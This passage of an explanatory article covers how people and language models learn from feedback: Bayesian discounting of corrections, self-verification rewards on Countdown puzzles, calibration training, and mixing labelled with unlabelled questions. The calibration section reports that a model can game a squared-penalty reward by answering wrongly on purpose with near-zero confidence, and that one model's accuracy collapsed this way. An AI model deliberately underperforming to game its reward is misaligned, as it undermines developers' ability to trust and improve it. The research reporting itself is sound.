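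In the third experiment, a right answer earned three points, a wrong one lost three, and people could give up two points to see the feedback. Those whose confidence levelled off sooner also stopped requesting feedback sooner (p = 0.01), even after the researchers adjusted for when accuracy levelled off. Once people stopped, they requested feedback again on only 3% of the remaining trials.

The reliability of the feedback may explain why these results differ from hypercorrection. When there are two possible answers, Bayes' rule gives the amount by which negative feedback should change a learner's mind:

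new odds of being right = old odds × (1 − reliability) ÷ reliability

| Confidence before | After 60% reliable feedback | After 75% reliable feedback | After 100% reliable feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 61% | 44% | 0% |
| 95% | 93% | 86% | 0% |

After negative feedback that is 75% reliable, the hesitant learner should lose 26 points of confidence and the confident learner only 9. If the feedback is completely reliable, the confident learner should lose more, because she started with more confidence. Butterfield and Metcalfe showed people the right answers, so a confident error could lead to a large correction. In the button task, a confident person had good reason to think the feedback was wrong.

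People discounted the feedback even more than Bayes' rule recommends. A model fitted their learning best when it assumed they treated the feedback as 60% reliable. They also discounted it more as they grew more confident. This did little harm in an experiment where confident people were nearly always right, but someone who was confidently wrong would probably discount accurate corrections too.

Feedback on the general-knowledge questions differed in reliability and also supplied the right answer, so either difference could explain the results. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying how reliable people's corrections are and whether they include the right answer.

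### When checking is easier than answering

For some tasks, a computer can provide completely reliable feedback with little computation. He and colleagues tested a looser version of this idea, in which a language model checks its own answers. They used Countdown puzzles, where the goal is to combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 2, 5, 8 and 25 can make 115 as 25 × 5 − 8 − 2. Checking this solution takes three calculations, but finding it may take many attempts, because there are 7,680 ways to combine four numbers using the four basic operations, although many are equivalent.

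He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. After the model wrote a solution, a second prompt asked it whether the solution was correct, and its verdict became the reward. Both models became more accurate than copies trained with an entropy reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less reliable as training began to favour wrong solutions that the model accepted. Their reliability then recovered, and the model's true success rate rose throughout.

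The 1.7B base model improved with only one of the two wordings of the second prompt that were tested. A version already trained to follow instructions improved with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward because it relies on a check that is easier than the task itself. But the model still does the checking, and its parameters change during training, so its judgments could drift, unlike a calculator's results. Self-verification is better described as a more informative kind of self-judgment, since it tests a specific property of the answer instead of measuring the model's confidence while writing it.

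Other tasks allow checks that don't depend on the model. A computer can test a proposed integral by calculating values at a few points, run a program against a set of tests, or verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. These checks don't weaken as the model improves. But no program can confirm a medical diagnosis, for example, from the wording of the answer alone.

Ordinary text is another source of feedback. Methods described by He and colleagues hide the next word or passage of an existing document and reward the model for predicting it. This provides an almost unlimited supply of answers, but they only show what somebody wrote, which may not be true.

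### Using true answers to improve confidence

Developers can also use correct answers to make a model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If this works, the model might need less feedback later.

In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B answer each question several times and measured how often the answers agreed. They then used the true answers to find out how accurate the models were at each level of agreement. For instance, if answers with 80% agreement were right 60% of the time, the researchers trained the model to state about 60% confidence in them.

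On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini's metacognitive sensitivity rose from 0.53, barely above chance, to 0.76. Its average calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04, while its accuracy hardly changed. Some of the improvement carried over to new subjects. After training on general knowledge and mathematics, its sensitivity on medical questions rose from 0.71 to 0.75. But training the model to pick which of two questions it was more confident about did not improve its confidence in individual answers.

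The true answers probably improved calibration more than sensitivity. They lowered a stated confidence of 80% to 60%, but answers with more agreement would normally still get higher confidence. Agreement, which majority voting already uses, provided most of the information that separates right answers from wrong ones. This training therefore helps people who read the stated confidence, but may add little to a reward based on votes.

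In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly trained models to state confidence that matched the consistency of their own answers. They also asked each model to predict how closely the two matched. If the match was better than average, an accurate prediction could double the weight of the reward for that match.

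The table shows how closely confidence matched consistency, where 1 is a perfect match, and the share of answers that were right.

| Model | Measure | Before | Standard reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Match with consistency | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | 55% | 59% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Match with consistency | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
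| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Accuracy | 31% | 40% | 41% |

The extra step made confidence match consistency better, but had little effect on accuracy. The researchers suggest that the step avoids the decline seen with other intrinsic rewards. Their experiments can't establish this, because their reward depended partly on whether answers were right. A model that repeats the same error every time can also match its own consistency perfectly by stating 100% confidence.

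Even a reward based on true answers can encourage a model to answer wrongly. One way to train calibration is to penalise the squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* points out that a model can avoid this penalty by answering wrongly on purpose and stating almost no confidence, which earns a reward of about 0. The table shows the average reward for a model that instead tries its best and states its true chance of being right.

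| Reward | 40% chance of being right | 80% chance of being right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty only | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| 1 for a right answer, minus the penalty | +0.16 | +0.64 |
| 1 for a right answer, minus twice the penalty | −0.08 | +0.48 |

With the penalty alone, a wrong answer always scores higher than an honest attempt, but with the double penalty it does so only on questions the model would probably get wrong.

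The results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct largely matched this arithmetic. Training with the penalty alone reduced its accuracy to almost zero. On the hardest questions in a test based on supplied documents, it got 21.0% right when the reward depended only on correctness, 20.3% with the single penalty plus a point for each right answer, and 9.6% with the double penalty.

To learn from its own confidence, a model also needs that confidence to distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* measured this separately from the ability to recognise hard tasks. After the model was trained on true outcomes, its confidence showed from the first step which household tasks it was likely to fail. Distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task remained harder.

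The same paper found that stated confidence can improve while token probabilities become less informative. Before training, token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three simulated environments. After training on recorded attempts at an online shopping task, stated confidence scored 0.85 for sensitivity and entropy scored 0.43, which is worse than chance. Common certainty-based rewards use token probabilities, so better stated confidence doesn't guarantee a better intrinsic reward.

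### How many labelled questions are enough?

Developers can also supply true answers to some questions and use an intrinsic reward for the rest. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *TraPO*. The table shows the model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests. "Labelled" questions come with the true answer.

| Training questions | Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
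| None | Untrained model | 19.0% |
| 45,000 unlabelled | Best intrinsic reward | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | True answers | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled | Simple mixing | 39.2–40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled | TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | True answers | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled | TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labelled | True answers | 45.5% |

The 1,000 labelled questions helped slightly more than 45,000 unlabelled ones. Adding 3,000 unlabelled questions with an ordinary intrinsic reward gained at most 0.6 points. Simple mixing may have achieved so little because a true answer to one question doesn't directly correct a wrong majority vote on another.

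TraPO uses the labelled questions to decide which unlabelled ones to trust. During training, it tracks the share of rollouts for each question that match the true answer if the question is labelled, or the majority answer if it isn't. It then trains on the unlabelled questions whose shares change most like the average for the labelled questions. For example, if the share for labelled questions typically rises from 30% to 70%, an unlabelled question with a similar rise is more likely to have a correct majority answer.

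TraPO used 4,000 labels, about 9% of the full set, and matched training on all 45,000. Most of that result came from the labels, since training on the 4,000 labelled questions alone brought the model to 43.1%.

Adding unlabelled questions to labelled ones can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues combined 1,000 labelled mathematics questions with 1,000 unlabelled questions from other subjects. Simple mixing with a majority-vote reward gave 35.2% on the mathematics tests, compared with 39.4% from the labelled questions alone and 41.0% with TraPO.

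Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMin*, report a similar reduction in labels. Their method learns from labelled questions how right and wrong rollouts differ, then uses those differences to judge rewards on unlabelled questions. With 10% of the labels, it outperformed full supervision. Several of the same researchers worked on both methods, so this result isn't independent confirmation.

Choosing carefully which questions to label might further reduce the number of labels needed. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) proposes selecting valuable questions to label instead of starting with a given set. *DE-Venus* (2026) combines a similar selection step with majority answers or intrinsic rewards for the remaining questions. Labels should be especially valuable where a model is confidently wrong, but those questions are hard to find because the model's confidence doesn't distinguish them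 from questions it answers correctly.

Most of this work concerns mathematics, but *DecomposeRL* (2026) applies the idea to checking claims against documents. Three of its seven rewards depend on the true verdict on a claim. For unlabelled claims, it replaces one of these three with a reward based on the majority verdict from the model's own attempts. That is reasonable when the document clearly settles the claim, since most attempts should then be correct.

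The number of labels needed probably depends on the model and the subject. A model whose majority answers are mostly right should need few, while one whose answers often share the same error could need far more than 10%.

### Feedback first, self-training later?

Newell's results suggest giving a model true answers first and letting it learn from itself once it is mostly right. The arithmetic of reinforcement learning also supports starting with true answers. If a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 80% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has an 83% chance of including a right answer that can be rewarded using the answer key.

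If self-training comes first and reduces the right answer's probability to 1%, the chance that a group contains at least one right answer falls to 8%. The other groups would contain only wrong answers, so none would be rewarded when checked against the answer key. People in hypercorrection experiments don't face this problem because they see the right answer. A developer could similarly train the model to imitate a correct solution.

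Yang and colleagues came closest to testing this order. TraPO starts with several rounds of training on labelled questions only. They varied the number of these rounds, using 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled questions.

| Rounds with labelled questions only | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 39.2% |
| 3 | 41.6% |
| 5 | 42.6% |
| 8 | 43.1% |
| 12 | 42.1% |

A longer start helped, up to about eight rounds. But it also gave TraPO more information for choosing unlabelled questions, which could explain the improvement. The labelled questions also stayed in the training afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when feedback stops.

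Other evidence is mixed. Earlier training on worked examples made Llama more stable under majority voting, but an instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-3B got worse from the start when trained with self-certainty. Zhao and colleagues saw a small benefit from training with self-certainty before true answers, but did not report a run in the reverse order.

None of these studies directly compared training on labelled questions first with training on them last. A fair test would train three copies of one model on the same labelled and unlabelled questions, for the same number of steps. One copy would get the labelled questions first, another last, and the third throughout training. If models resemble the people in Newell's experiment, the first copy should do better than the second. The third might do best, since the benefit of starting with labelled questions can fade.
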